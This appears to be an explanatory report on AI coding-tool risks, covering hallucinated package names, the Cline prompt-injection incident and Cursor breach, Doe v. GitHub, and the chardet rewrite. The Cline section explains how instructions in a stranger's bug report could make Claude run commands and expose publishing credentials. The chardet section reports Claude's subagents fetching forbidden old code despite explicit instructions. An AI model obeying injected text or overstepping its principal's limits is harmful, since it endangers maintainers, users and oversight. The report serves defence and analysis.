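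A real package can also be the wrong one. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, gives the example of a model that recommends `tabula` for extracting tables from PDF files. The PyPI package of that name formats plain-text tables and had its last release in 2012, whereas the PDF tool is `tabula-py`.

In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested a detector on small models that developers can run themselves, using many prompts meant to provoke mistakes. About half of the detector's 179 warnings concerned packages that existed on PyPI, so checking only whether a package exists would have missed them. That share probably overstates the problem, because 36 of the warnings were for `pil`. Some of that code may have been fine, since `PIL` is the correct import name for the Pillow image library.

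A developer or a program can catch more suspicious packages by checking a package's age, author and number of releases than by checking only that it exists. Hillah and colleagues built such a check, and in requests for obscure libraries it flagged two packages that a plain lookup would have accepted. They put the chance of a problem at only about 30% and did not claim that either package was malicious. A warning like this is a reason to inspect the package, but new, honest projects will trigger it too.

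A lockfile pins a program's dependencies by recording the exact version of every package it uses, and the installer fetches only those versions. Nesbitt (2026) recommends that agents install strictly from the lockfile and submit any new dependency for review. This prevents an agent from adding a package unnoticed, but the reviewer still has to judge whether the new name is right, because the installer will keep fetching a malicious package once it is in the lockfile.

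Nesbitt also proposes that agents wait 24 to 72 hours before installing a newly published version, since most malicious packages disappear within days. Several package managers, including pnpm and Yarn, now have a setting for this (Willison, 2026, *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*). Waiting may help less against slopsquatting, because an attacker can register a name months before anyone installs the package, and a package with hardly any downloads may go unnoticed for longer.

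Some malicious packages will get through, so it matters what they can reach. Nesbitt advises installing packages in an isolated environment that has no passwords or access keys. Turning off install scripts, which run automatically during installation, removes one common route of attack, but it doesn't stop code that runs when the program loads the package. The packages in the August campaign contained such code.

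Constrained output prevents the model from writing unknown package names. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares each possible next token with a list of permitted packages whenever the model is writing an install command. If the list has only `numpy` and `numba`, then after `num` the software allows `py` or `ba` and sets the probability of everything else to zero. It lets the name end only when it is complete. In tests on five models, the rate of invented names fell to zero for all five, and each answer took 0.05 to 0.3 seconds longer.

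The zero means only that every name in an install command was on the list. The model may still choose the wrong package from it, and a list copied from the whole registry will include whatever attackers have registered. A shorter list of reviewed packages would be safer, but someone has to maintain it. The method also has to run inside the software that picks the tokens, so it is mainly an option for model providers and people who run their own models.

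Providers can also give the model registry data before it answers. Djire and colleagues found that this reduced invented names in 18 of 32 combinations of small model and programming language. Retraining had a larger effect in the 2024 study. It cut one DeepSeek model's rate of invented names from 16.1% to 2.7%, but the share of programming problems the model solved fell from 51.4% to 25.3%.

### Who should do what

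Developers have the most direct responsibility, because they decide what an agent may install and which passwords it can reach. A malicious package in a finished program may also harm the program's users, who had no say in the choice. Under the ACM's duty to avoid harm, it is reasonable to ask professionals to review each new dependency, though less reasonable to expect every developer to recognise a well-made fake among several hundred packages.

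Model providers can find the invented names before attackers do. Churilov's test of five models cost an estimated $1,160 in fees, which is trivial for a company that sells models and affordable for an attacker. A provider that runs such a test before each release could block the most persistent names in its own products. However, Churilov points out that retraining at one company leaves the shared names in other companies' models.

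Only registries can protect everyone by blocking attackers from registering a name. Reserving every invented name would be impractical, since the 2024 study alone found 205,474, and some would suit honest projects. Reserving the few dozen shared names that outsiders can still register would be much less work. Registries also have records of failed installs, which show the names that people and agents are trying to fetch. Nesbitt warns that if those records leaked, attackers could use them to choose which names to register.

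This works only if registries accept reports. PyPI's security team reviewed Churilov's list, but npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports, and its support site redirected them to a bug bounty programme, which did not suit this kind of finding.

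## The Cline incident: instructions hidden in text that an agent reads

On the morning of 17 February 2026, developers who installed the command-line tool for Cline, an open-source coding agent, also got a second AI agent, OpenClaw, which they hadn't asked for. The Cline package installed OpenClaw for about eight hours. Checking for invented package names would not have helped these developers, because they were installing the right package from its official place on npm.

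Someone had published the altered version with a stolen credential, a secret code that npm accepts as proof that a release comes from Cline. The thief probably got it through an AI system that sorted the project's bug reports. Anyone could send this system a report, which left it open to prompt injection.

### How the altered release came about

Cline's maintainers set up an automated job on 21 December 2025 to save themselves work. Whenever someone opened an issue (a bug report or a request) on the project's GitHub page, the job started Anthropic's Claude, which analysed the issue and wrote a first response. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could set off the job, and Claude could run commands on the machine that ran the job.

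The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the danger within days and reported it privately on 1 January. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) lists three later attempts to reach the company, none of which got more than a ticket number in reply. He published the details on 9 February, and Cline removed the job within half an hour.

Cline then began replacing the credentials that the flaw might have exposed, but it deleted the wrong npm credential and left the exposed one working. npm's management page showed no active credentials, so the team thought it had finished. The next day, Khan forwarded an anonymous message from someone who claimed to hold working Cline credentials, and Cline replied that it had replaced them all. On 17 February, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, someone used the exposed credential to publish version 2.3.0. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and revoked the credential.

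Cline's post-mortem doesn't include the number of people who installed the altered version. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. That fits the package's normal traffic. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days up to the attack, or an average of about 4,650 every eight hours. Automated build machines also download packages, so the attack probably affected fewer than 4,000 people.

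The harm seems to have been small. Cline found that the tool was identical to the previous version except for an added install script that fetched OpenClaw, a legitimate program. Plate thought the attack was more like a prank. Likhith was more concerned, because OpenClaw has broad access to a computer and its background service could give an attacker a lasting foothold, but Plate found that the script didn't install or start that service. Likhith also pointed to a serious flaw in older versions of OpenClaw, but this should not have mattered because the script fetched the latest version.

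### What Khan showed and what the attacker did

Khan tested only the first step, on a copy of the project and with a private Claude account. Claude ran the test command in every attempt. Khan inferred the remaining steps between the bug report and the publishing credentials from Cline's configuration and similar flaws in other projects. By this reasoning, an attacker could also have altered Cline's editor extension, which is far more popular than the command-line tool.

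| | What Khan considered possible | What happened on 17 February |
|---|---|---|
| Altered product | Editor extension and command-line tool | Command-line tool only |
| Reach | Millions of developers | About 4,000 downloads |
| Added software | Any malware | OpenClaw |

There is good evidence that someone tried this route. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An account whose name imitated GitHub's automation account had opened it on 28 January, twelve days before Khan went public. The issue reused text from Khan's tests, which anyone could see because Khan's test copy was public. A few days later, Cline's nightly release job began to fail in a way that Khan recognised as a sign of tampering.

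The link between that issue and the stolen credential is still an inference. Bargury could not recover the code the issue was meant to load, and Khan writes only that the publisher of the altered release was "presumably" the same person. Bargury believes this was a bug hunter giving a demonstration, partly because the same account had probed another company's test project shortly before. The Hacker News (2026) reported at the time that the attacker's identity and aims were unclear.

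The anonymous message to Khan also mentioned a credential for Open VSX, one of the stores that carry the editor extension. Cline replaced that credential on 9 February and found no unauthorised releases there. If the message was truthful, its sender may have been able to alter the extension for several days but chose not to. Bargury therefore objected to the official rating of the incident as low severity. The rating fits the damage fairly well but gives little indication of how much access the attacker had.

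### Why a model follows instructions in a bug report

The job inserted each issue's title directly into Claude's prompt, next to the maintainers' instructions. A person would know that the instructions came from an employer and the title from a stranger, but Claude received both in the same sequence of tokens. Words in the title that looked like an instruction could therefore make Claude more likely to run a command, just as the maintainers' words did.

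Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) contrasts prompt injection with an older attack, SQL injection. In that attack, someone types a database command into, for example, a search box, and a carelessly written program passes it on as part of its own command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never runs the text. Models have no such separation, and ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's warning that the problem may never be fully solved.

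Developers of AI systems can train a model to give some instructions priority, mark outside text as data, or scan it for attacks. These measures can make attacks fail more often, but the NCSC regards them all as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology lacks. Khan's tests are weak evidence of how well the measures work now, because they used Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, and Khan doesn't give the number of attempts. Reducing the success rate of attacks is still poor protection for a job that any stranger can trigger as often as they like.

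### Why the agent's access decided the damage

The NCSC suggests thinking of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A deputy here is a program with powers that the person talking to it lacks, and an attacker who confuses the program can use those powers. If Claude had only been able to read issues and attach labels, a successful injection would have produced a wrong label.

Cline's team had limited some of what Claude could do. The job could read the project's code but not change it, and the only secret it could access directly was the key to Cline's Anthropic account. But Claude could run commands, and its job shared a store of temporary files with the project's other automated jobs. One of those jobs published a test version every night and had publishing credentials. Anyone who controlled Claude's job could tamper with files that the nightly job would later use, and so take control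 of that job too.

The credentials for the test version also worked for the real product. npm ties credentials to a package, and Cline published both versions under the same package name. The editor stores tie them to a publisher, and both versions had the same publisher. Cline concluded that letting a model run commands while it reads strangers' text amounts to letting every GitHub user run commands. The maintainers would never have allowed this knowingly, but no single setting made it obvious that they were allowing it.

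### The Cursor case: a similar result without prompt injection

Eight months later, another attacker used more conventional means to distribute a tampered coding tool to developers. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has its own extension marketplace. For about eleven hours on 29 October 2026, the marketplace delivered malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. Cursor's *Security notice* says that at most 5,000 users were affected. The extension sent details of the user's computer to the attacker and tried to give the attacker remote control. The attempt to gain control failed on most computers because the malicious code contained errors and usually lacked administrator rights.

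Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published two weeks later, traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had given to Fireworks, a company that trained and ran models for it. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker used it to copy stored records of agent sessions. A few records contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used these to get into some of Cursor's internal tools, found more credentials and eventually used one to replace the extension on the marketplace's servers. Anthropic had not published the malicious copies.

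A model that never followed instructions from strangers would have blocked the suspected route into Cline, but it would have made no difference to the conventional attack on Cursor. After the first step, the Cline attack was also an ordinary supply-chain attack, in which someone steals a credential, alters trusted software and waits for people to install it. The Cursor attack did more harm because it delivered actual malware.

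Agents played a part in the break-in at Cursor through their stored session records. These records can include the files an agent opened and the output of its commands, so a password may be stored unintentionally. Cursor says that fewer than 0.01% of its customers had credentials exposed this way, which was still enough to start the break-in. The attacker also found credentials that users had sent to the support team, so this kind of leak is not unique to agents.

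### What the defences cost

Cline could have stopped the attack at the first step by not letting Claude run commands. Khan recommended limiting it to reading files and a few necessary GitHub functions. A system that sorts bug reports would lose little except the ability to try out a reported bug. A coding agent would lose far more, because it needs commands to run tests and install packages, which is much of the reason for using one. A developer can instead let the agent run commands but keep production passwords and publishing credentials away from it. This also limits what the agent can destroy by mistake.

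In May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and five partner agencies gave similar advice in their guidance on agents. According to TechInformed, they warn organisations against giving agents broad or unrestricted access and tell them to begin with low-risk tasks.

Isolation, which Nesbitt recommends for installing packages, has to cover everything that leaves the agent's environment. Cline's job already ran on a temporary machine, but the shared files outlasted it and reached the release job. Cline has stopped using shared files in its release jobs, which Khan estimates adds a few minutes to each build. On a developer's own computer, most of the extra work is setting up a separate environment and deciding which files and passwords each task needs.

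Human approval requires someone to be available to give it, which defeats the purpose of a system meant to answer bug reports unattended. It is more practical with a coding agent. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, cites measurements by the security company Bloom of two or three direct package installations a day on developers' machines. A person could approve that many, but they would see a package name and probably not what its install script does. Approval also works only if it can't be bypassed. Cline told Khan that its production releases already needed a maintainer's approval, but the stolen credential let the attacker publish to npm without that approval.

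Separate publishing credentials would have kept the nightly job from endangering the real product. Khan suggested publishing test versions under another package name, though testers would have to switch to it. npm also offers trusted publishing, which replaces a long-lasting credential with a short-lived one issued to a particular release job. Plate found that Cline had turned this on but had apparently left a long-lasting credential working. Turning off long-lasting credentials takes some setup, and developers can then no longer publish from a laptop in an emergency.

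Even with trusted publishing, an attacker who controls the release job can publish while it runs. Bloom also found that more than 1,500 npm packages were open to attack because the system identified a project by its name rather than its permanent number. Adebayo reports that GitHub fixed this flaw on 2 October 2026.

The easiest preventive measures did not involve AI. Cline received Khan's report 27 days before the hostile issue appeared, so responding promptly could have prevented the theft. After the theft, Cline could still have prevented the February release by checking that the cancelled credential no longer worked. It now makes this check.

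### Who carried the risk

The sorting system saved time for Cline's maintainers, while most of the risk fell on people who installed their software. They had chosen Cline but had no say in how it handled bug reports. Both tampered tools were gone within half a day, so a waiting period like the one Nesbitt proposes for agents would have protected users from both. It would also delay real security fixes.

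A developer's computer often holds passwords to systems that store customers' data, so malware in a coding tool can expose people who have never heard of the tool. At Cursor, the attacker copied emails between customers and the support team, along with old source code that contained business contacts. Avoiding the Claude Code extension would not have protected anyone whose details were in those files.

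## Doe v. GitHub: attribution for code used in training

In November 2022, programmers who had published open-source code on GitHub sued the company, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI, because Copilot could reproduce their code without the credit that their licences required. On 16 September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, rejected their main claim in *Doe v. GitHub*. The ruling left two claims for breach of contract undecided.

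### What the programmers alleged

*Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight* (Levi, Ghaemmaghami and Morgan, 2024) reports that two anonymous developers brought the original complaint and others joined later. The plaintiffs said that OpenAI had trained the model behind Copilot on billions of lines of code from public GitHub repositories, much of it under licences that required credit. They said Copilot sometimes returned passages of this code almost word for word, without a name, copyright notice or licence.

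In their *Appellants' Opening Brief*, the programmers' lawyers, Saveri, Young and colleagues (2025), pointed to examples from their clients' own code and to code from the video game Quake III. Tim Davis, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, had also found "large chunks" of his own code in Copilot's output. According to the lawyers, early versions of Copilot often reproduced the licence text too, and the companies then changed the system to leave it out. The lawyers could not say whether the companies had deleted the notices from the training data or designed the model to drop them from its output.

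Some of the missing notices also have a more innocent explanation. Programmers usually put the licence at the top of a file, and Copilot often had to complete a function further down. A model can complete such a function correctly without reaching a point where a notice is likely to come next.

No court has tested any of this evidence. The judges had to assume the allegations were true and decide whether the alleged conduct would break the law.

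### What section 1202(b) forbids

Section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 protects copyright management information, which includes a work's title, the names of its author and copyright owner, and its terms of use.

The section forbids intentionally removing or altering this information without permission, or distributing copies of a work knowing that someone has removed it. Either act is unlawful only if the person knew, or had good reason to know, that it would help or hide copyright infringement. A developer who downloads an MIT-licensed file, deletes the author's name and publishes the rest as original work would probably violate the section. Independently writing a similar file does not involve removing this information.

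The digital rights group EFF (2025) pointed out that the programmers relied on this section and did not claim that Copilot's output infringed their copyright. One possible reason is that American authors normally have to register a copyright before they can sue for infringement, and few open-source programmers register theirs. Most courts have not required registration for claims under section 1202.

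A court can award $2,500 to $25,000 per violation without proof of financial loss, so 10,000 violations would cost at least $25 million. Saveri and colleagues argued that Copilot had produced tens of thousands. Bersh (2026) warns in the *Stanford Law Review* that courts have applied the knowledge requirement so loosely that it hardly limits this liability.

### From "identical" to "removed"

Judge Jon Tigar of the federal trial court at first let the DMCA claim go ahead. The companies then argued that the section applies only if the copy is identical to the original apart from the missing information. The complaint's examples differed slightly from the originals, so Tigar dismissed the claim, for the last time in June 2024. Other trial courts had disagreed on this point, and Tigar allowed an immediate appeal and paused the rest of the case.

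Saveri and colleagues objected that the word "identical" appears elsewhere in the DMCA but not in section 1202. Under Tigar's reading, they argued, anyone could strip an author's name from a work and escape liability by making one cosmetic change. This objection is strong, and Saveri and colleagues say the companies did not defend the identity rule on appeal. The companies argued instead that Copilot had never removed anything from the programmers' files.

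The appeal court's opinion, *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026), deals with three questions:

1. **Could the programmers sue at all?** A person who sues in a federal court must have suffered an injury or face a real risk of one. The court found it plausible that Copilot would reproduce the programmers' code, and that was enough.
2. **Did Copilot's output violate section 1202(b)?** The court said no. On the programmers' own description, Copilot generates new works that never contained the notices, so it does not remove notices from an existing copy.
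3. **Did the companies violate it when they prepared the training data?** The court declined to decide. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reports that the programmers had not given sufficient notice that they wanted to pursue this theory.

The unanswered question about training data may be the most important for later cases. If a company copied a file with its notice and deleted the notice before training, it removed the notice from an existing copy in the ordinary sense. *Doe v. GitHub* doesn't rule out a claim on that basis, though a plaintiff would still have to prove that this happened and that the company had reason to know it would help or hide infringement.

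The court's answer about output is harder for authors to accept, because someone whose function appears in a stranger's program without credit suffers the same loss whether a person deleted the name or a model never generated it. But section 1202(b) forbids removal, and Congress did not write a general duty to give credit. EFF had argued that a win for the programmers would in effect create one.

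EFF and CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed briefs supporting the companies. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026), EFF calls the decision a win for internet users and programmers. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) goes further and credits the court with saving AI training, although the judges did not decide whether training infringes copyright. CCIA acknowledges that, under the ruling, generated code can still violate copyright or the DMCA, and a close resemblance between two works can be indirect evidence that someone removed a notice.

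Courts outside the western states don't have to follow the decision. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York let the publisher Ziff Davis pursue a claim that OpenAI had intentionally removed copyright information, as the lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) reported. Bersh proposes a different limit, making a company liable only for output that exactly matches its training data. A filter can detect such matches, so the company could avoid them.

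### The contract claims

The programmers have two remaining claims. The first is that the companies broke the terms of the open-source licences by reproducing code without credit. The second is that GitHub broke its own terms of service, which the programmers say included a promise not to sell users' code.

Judge Tigar let the licence claim go ahead in 2024 but dismissed the requests for unjust enrichment and punitive damages, according to National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case*. Both contract claims were on hold during the appeal, which did not concern them, and neither has been decided yet.

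These claims fit the programmers' complaint better than the DMCA does, because a licence directly sets out what a user owes the author. But the programmers would have to show that the companies needed the licence. If copyright law already allows training on the code, the companies may not need permission or have to accept the licence's conditions. Damages are also a problem, because it is hard to put a price on missing credit for code that the author gave away.

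### How a model comes to reproduce code

Researchers call it memorisation when a model reproduces a passage from its training data. If the passage appeared often enough in that data, the model may assign nearly all the probability to the original's next token at every step.

A model is likely to reproduce a long passage only if it gives each correct token a very high probability. If that probability is 0.9, the model will produce a 50-token passage, or very roughly 150 characters of code, about once in 200 attempts, because 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.005. At 0.99 per token, it will produce the passage in about 60% of attempts. A long match is therefore rarely a coincidence, except in routine code that most programmers would write the same way.

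Saveri and colleagues cite research in which memorisation increased with the size of the model and the number of times a passage appeared in the training data. Popular open-source code is therefore most at risk of being memorised, because programmers have copied it into many other projects. Some of those copies have probably lost their attribution notices, so a model may learn a passage largely from files that don't name its author.

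The rate most often mentioned in the case comes from GitHub's early research, which found that about 1% of Copilot's suggestions included a passage of more than about 150 characters that matched its training data. In 2024 Weiwei Xu and colleagues tested 14 models with *LiCoEval*, a benchmark of licence compliance. Even for leading models, 0.88% to 2.01% of the code they generated was strikingly similar to existing open-source code, and most models failed to give the right licence, especially for copyleft code.

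Both measurements are too old to give a rate for the agents of late 2026. A modern agent writes far more code per request than the early Copilot did, so even a much lower rate could mean a copied passage in a large project. But a match isn't necessarily an infringement, because the passage may be too routine for copyright to protect, or the developer may have already done everything the licence requires.

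### What the matching filters do

In 2022, GitHub added a filter to Copilot that compares suggestions with public code on GitHub. A developer can set it to block matches of about 150 characters or more. The three lines of OpenSC code quoted earlier have about 80 characters, so a copy of those lines alone would not trigger it.

A developer who allows matches can use a feature called code referencing. Copilot then shows which repositories contain the matching code and links to details of any licence GitHub has identified for them. The developer can keep the notice and follow the licence's other terms, or rewrite the passage.

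The filter misses code that the model has changed. If the model reproduces a distinctive function with new variable names, the filter may find no exact match, although the function could still infringe the author's copyright. A reference can also lead to the wrong person, because the matching repository may have copied the code without credit.

Saveri and colleagues treat the filter as evidence that the companies knew about the copying and left it to customers to stop it. They have a point about the default, since someone who wants the code without its author's name can allow matches and ignore the links. The filter also shows that credit is technically possible in the clearest cases, and a developer loses little by turning it on. With tools that have no such filter, developers can search the web for unusual lines or run a scanner that compares their code with known open-source projects.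 Such checks make most sense for long, specialised passages the developers couldn't have written themselves.

### Where the courts stand on training

Attribution is a separate question from whether a company may copy protected work to train a model. American courts decide the second question under fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. The European Union has an exception for text and data mining, which lets companies copy works for automated analysis unless the owner has opted out.

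| Case | Court and date | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Federal trial court, California, June 2025 | Books | Training was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated books was not |
| Kadrey v. Meta | Federal trial court, California, June 2025 | Books | Training was fair use on the evidence in that case |
| GEMA v. OpenAI | Munich Regional Court, November 2025 | Song lyrics | Memorised lyrics in the model and its output infringed copyright |
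| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | US Court of Appeals, Third Circuit, September 2026 | Summaries of legal points | Training was not fair use |

*Bartz* is the most favourable of these rulings to AI companies, although Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated copies. The plaintiffs did not claim that the model's output copied their books. The programmers in *Doe v. GitHub* did complain about copying in the output, so *Bartz* gives less support to a coding tool that reproduces long passages.

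In *Kadrey*, the authors lost mainly because they had too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. The judge, Chhabria (2025), then also rejected their section 1202 claim, reasoning that a company can't intend to help infringement if its intended use is fair. If other judges agree, a ruling that training is fair use could also defeat many claims about notices deleted from training data.

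GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, showed the Munich court that simple prompts could make ChatGPT reproduce song lyrics. The court concluded that the model's parameters held copies of the lyrics and that the exception for data mining did not cover those copies. OpenAI could appeal. If higher courts accept this reasoning, it could also apply to memorised code, and filtering the output would not remove the copy inside the model.

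*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* was the first US appeals court ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross had used summaries from Westlaw, a legal research service, to train a competing search tool. The court stressed that Ross wanted to compete directly and used the material for a very similar purpose (*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). The ruling is a poor guide to coding models because Ross's tool only returned passages from existing court decisions and did not generate text.

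Lawyers disagree about how far *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* reaches. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) presents the case as a warning to companies that build generative models. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The rule matters a great deal for short, functional code. Programmers may also find a fair use defence harder to defeat than novelists do, because the Supreme Court gave weight to software's functional nature when it ruled in 2021 that Google's copying of Java interface code was fair use.

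A dispute between music publishers and Anthropic may soon produce a more relevant ruling, because the case concerns both training and output. The publishers say that Anthropic infringed the copyright in the lyrics of 499 songs. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited *Doe v. GitHub* the day after the decision, and that the court had scheduled a hearing for 21 October. For now, a developer can't say that the law has either approved or forbidden training on public code.

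### Credit, reciprocity and free learning

The programmers' ethical claim doesn't depend on section 1202. They gave their work away on the condition that they be credited, and a company that uses the code without crediting them ignores that condition. Credit can also help a programmer find a job, as one participant in DORA's interviews noted, and with it users can see where to report bugs.

Reciprocity is a separate claim, and it matters most to authors who chose copyleft licenses so that others would share their improvements. If a company uses a model trained on copyleft code to write a closed-source product, those authors get neither credit nor improvements. Many of them also uploaded their code years before anyone could have expected GitHub to sell a product trained on it.

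One argument against requiring attribution is that programmers have always learned by reading each other's code. They don't list every project that taught them a skill, and copyright doesn't require them to. Open-source licences also allow commercial use, often by companies that contribute nothing. A duty to credit every source of a skill would also burden human programmers, and it would hurt newcomers more than large firms with legal departments.

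Scale weakens the comparison with human learning. A person who learns from a project may later report a bug or become a maintainer, whereas a company can train a model on millions of projects at once and sell the result to people who never visit those projects. This is a good reason to ask AI companies to give something back, for example by funding maintainers or releasing models openly. It is a weaker reason to demand credit for each line, because no one can say which of the billions of training lines produced an ordinary loop.

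The duty to give credit is therefore strongest when a long and distinctive passage has an identifiable source. Naming the author then takes a minute and restores most of what the author asked for. A developer who finds such a match should treat it like code copied from a website, even if the model's maker broke no law in training on it. Cases with no matching text are harder, as when someone uses a model to rewrite a whole project under a new licence. Some authors now restrict training in their licences instead of relying on other people's sense of fairness.

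## The chardet rewrite: replacing copyleft code with AI-written code

On 2 March 2026 Dan Blanchard, who maintains the Python library chardet, released a new version that Anthropic's Claude had written in about five days. Earlier versions were under the LGPL, a relatively mild GNU copyleft licence, but Blanchard put the new one under the permissive MIT licence. Two days later Mark Pilgrim, who wrote the library in 2006, objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence.

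The chardet *Changelog* (2026) and Meeker's *The Chardet Controversy* give the release date as 2 March. Willison (2026), writing on 5 March in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, said the release had come out two days earlier, on 3 March. Time zones may explain the difference, and the changelog is the project's own record.

### Why Blanchard wanted a new licence

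Chardet is a Python program that guesses the encoding of a text, which determines the characters its bytes stand for. The byte 233, for example, means é in one common Windows encoding and the Russian letter й in another, so a program that guesses wrong displays nonsense. Other Python programs rely heavily on chardet, which gets more than 130 million downloads a month.

Pilgrim made the first version of chardet by translating Mozilla's C++ code into Python, and Blanchard traces the LGPL back to that code. Blanchard took over as maintainer in 2012. In 2015 Python's developers considered adding chardet to the standard library, but the LGPL ruled it out. According to *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026), only the copyright holders could change the licence, and Blanchard wrote in 2021 that there was no real way to do it.

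Five years later he replaced the code instead, partly because of the licence and partly because the old design had become very slow. In the project's own benchmark, version 7.0.0 was 41 times as fast as version 6.0.0.

### How the process differed from a clean-room rewrite

The best-known clean-room rewrite is Compaq's 1982 version of the IBM BIOS, the built-in software that starts a PC. One team studied IBM's program and wrote a specification, and a second team wrote the new program from it. The method gives a company a simple defence, because people who have never seen the original can't have copied it.

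| | Clean-room rewrite | chardet 7.0.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the specification | People who had studied the original | Blanchard, its maintainer for over 12 years |
| Who wrote the code | People who had never seen the original | Claude, which had learned the old code in training |
| What kept them apart | A strict barrier between two teams | Instructions to Claude and an empty repository |

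Blanchard acknowledged to Pilgrim that the usual separation "did not exist here". He argued that a clean room is only a way to ensure that the new code is independent, and that he could show its independence by comparing the two programs. The law seems to support him on the first point. In *Sony v. Connectix*, which Blanchard cites in *Everything Claude Saw*, an appeals court found fair use even though Connectix had copied Sony's code during development. But a developer who skips the clean room can't use separation as a simple defence and has to rely on the comparison.

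Blanchard used Claude partly because he knew the old code and thought people would doubt the independence of anything he typed himself. Meeker similarly describes the AI as a neutral actor between the new code and the person who knows the original. This argument is less convincing because Claude had also learned the original.

To find out how much Claude had learned about chardet, Blanchard asked it to describe the library's design from memory, without searching the web. The answer covered most of the design, including the tables the old code used to check whether a byte sequence was valid, but it left out several components, got a formula wrong and invented names for three states that have only numbers in the code. Blanchard concludes that the model couldn't reliably reconstruct the source. The test is weak evidence for that, because a model may describe a program badly and still complete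 a familiar passage of it almost word for word.

A model that had not been trained on the old code would be closer to Compaq's second team. The Free Software Foundation Europe's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) mentions GPT-NL, a Dutch project that trains models only on public and permissively licensed material. But most developers will prefer a stronger general model, which has probably been trained on any popular project they want to replace.

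### What Claude read during the rewrite

Blanchard told Claude not to look at the existing chardet code or use any GPL or LGPL code. On the first day, 25 February, one of Claude's subagents (helper agents that handle part of a task) tried to list the files in his copy of the old project. Blanchard refused permission for that command and for another the subagent tried next. The attempts stopped after he moved the new repository to a folder away from the old one.

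His log lists these later occasions on which Claude read old files:

- On 25 February, Blanchard had Claude read a file that sorts encodings by era and two files that helped prepare language data. He had written nearly all of this code himself.
- On 26 February, Claude read a short file from two old versions to see how to call their functions in a speed test.
- On 27 February, subagents fetched `universaldetector.py`, a central file of the old program, without being asked. All 567 or so lines of it entered Claude's context.

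Blanchard calls the last of these the biggest exposure. Claude had finished the new detection code two days earlier and was making the new version accept the old one's settings, which limits how much the file could have influenced. He also points out that Git, which records a project's changes, attributes 510 of the lines to him and 32 to Pilgrim. However, Git credits whoever last changed a line, and Blanchard acknowledges that the file still contains design patterns from Mozilla. According to the log, Claude never opened the files that did the detecting, though it searched some of them for encoding names.

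The log is the maintainer's own account, and he has an obvious interest in the result. His first reply to Pilgrim said that he had started "with no access to the old source tree", but Willison noticed in the published plan that Claude had consulted one of the old files. The log is far more thorough than that reply, but it is not quite consistent. Its summary lists three sessions in which subagents read old code despite instructions, while the detailed entries cover five sessions, in three of which Blanchard had asked for the files. He has published the transcripts, so critics can check the entries, but they have to trust him that the set is complete.

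A developer who attempts something similar should keep the old code off the machine and block the agent from fetching it online. Blanchard says he should have set stricter limits. Despite explicit instructions, Claude's subagents searched for the old code, first on his computer and then on GitHub.

### What the similarity tests show

Blanchard compared 19 versions of chardet using JPlag and Copydetect, two programs that universities run to detect plagiarism. JPlag ignores names and layout and looks for matching sequences of code elements, such as assignments and function calls. Copydetect compares fingerprints, which are short values calculated from overlapping pieces of each file's text.

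| Comparison | JPlag average | JPlag maximum | Copydetect average | Copydetect maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30% | 80.05% | 67.35% | 100% |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.30% | 3.30% | 59.21% |

The 0.04% average is low partly because the two versions differ so much in size. Version 6.0.0 has about 293,000 lines, most of them generated tables, while version 7.0.0 has about 4,000. Both JPlag figures rise in proportion to the amount of matching code, so if all of version 7.0.0 had come from the old program, the maximum would have been 77 times higher, at 100%, but the average would still have been only about 3%. The maximum is therefore the better measure of copying, and at 1.30% it is very low. It comes from three short matches: a block of import statements, routine code for reading command-line options, and a list of language codes that happens to resemble an unrelated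 list of settings.

The 59% match Copydetect found is for a three-line file that starts the program, which most Python packages have in similar form. The 10% match between the old and new versions of the main detector file is more interesting. Part of it comes from the public interface, which Blanchard kept on purpose, but both versions also count zero bytes in the same way and contain a similar table of equivalent encodings.

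He also used Git to count the lines that Pilgrim was the last to change. There were 7,188 in version 1.0, 1,207 in version 6.0.0 and none in version 7.0.0, even with Git's most thorough search for copied lines. However, Git's records don't reliably show who wrote the code, since they attribute all 3,931 lines of the new version to Blanchard although Claude wrote them.

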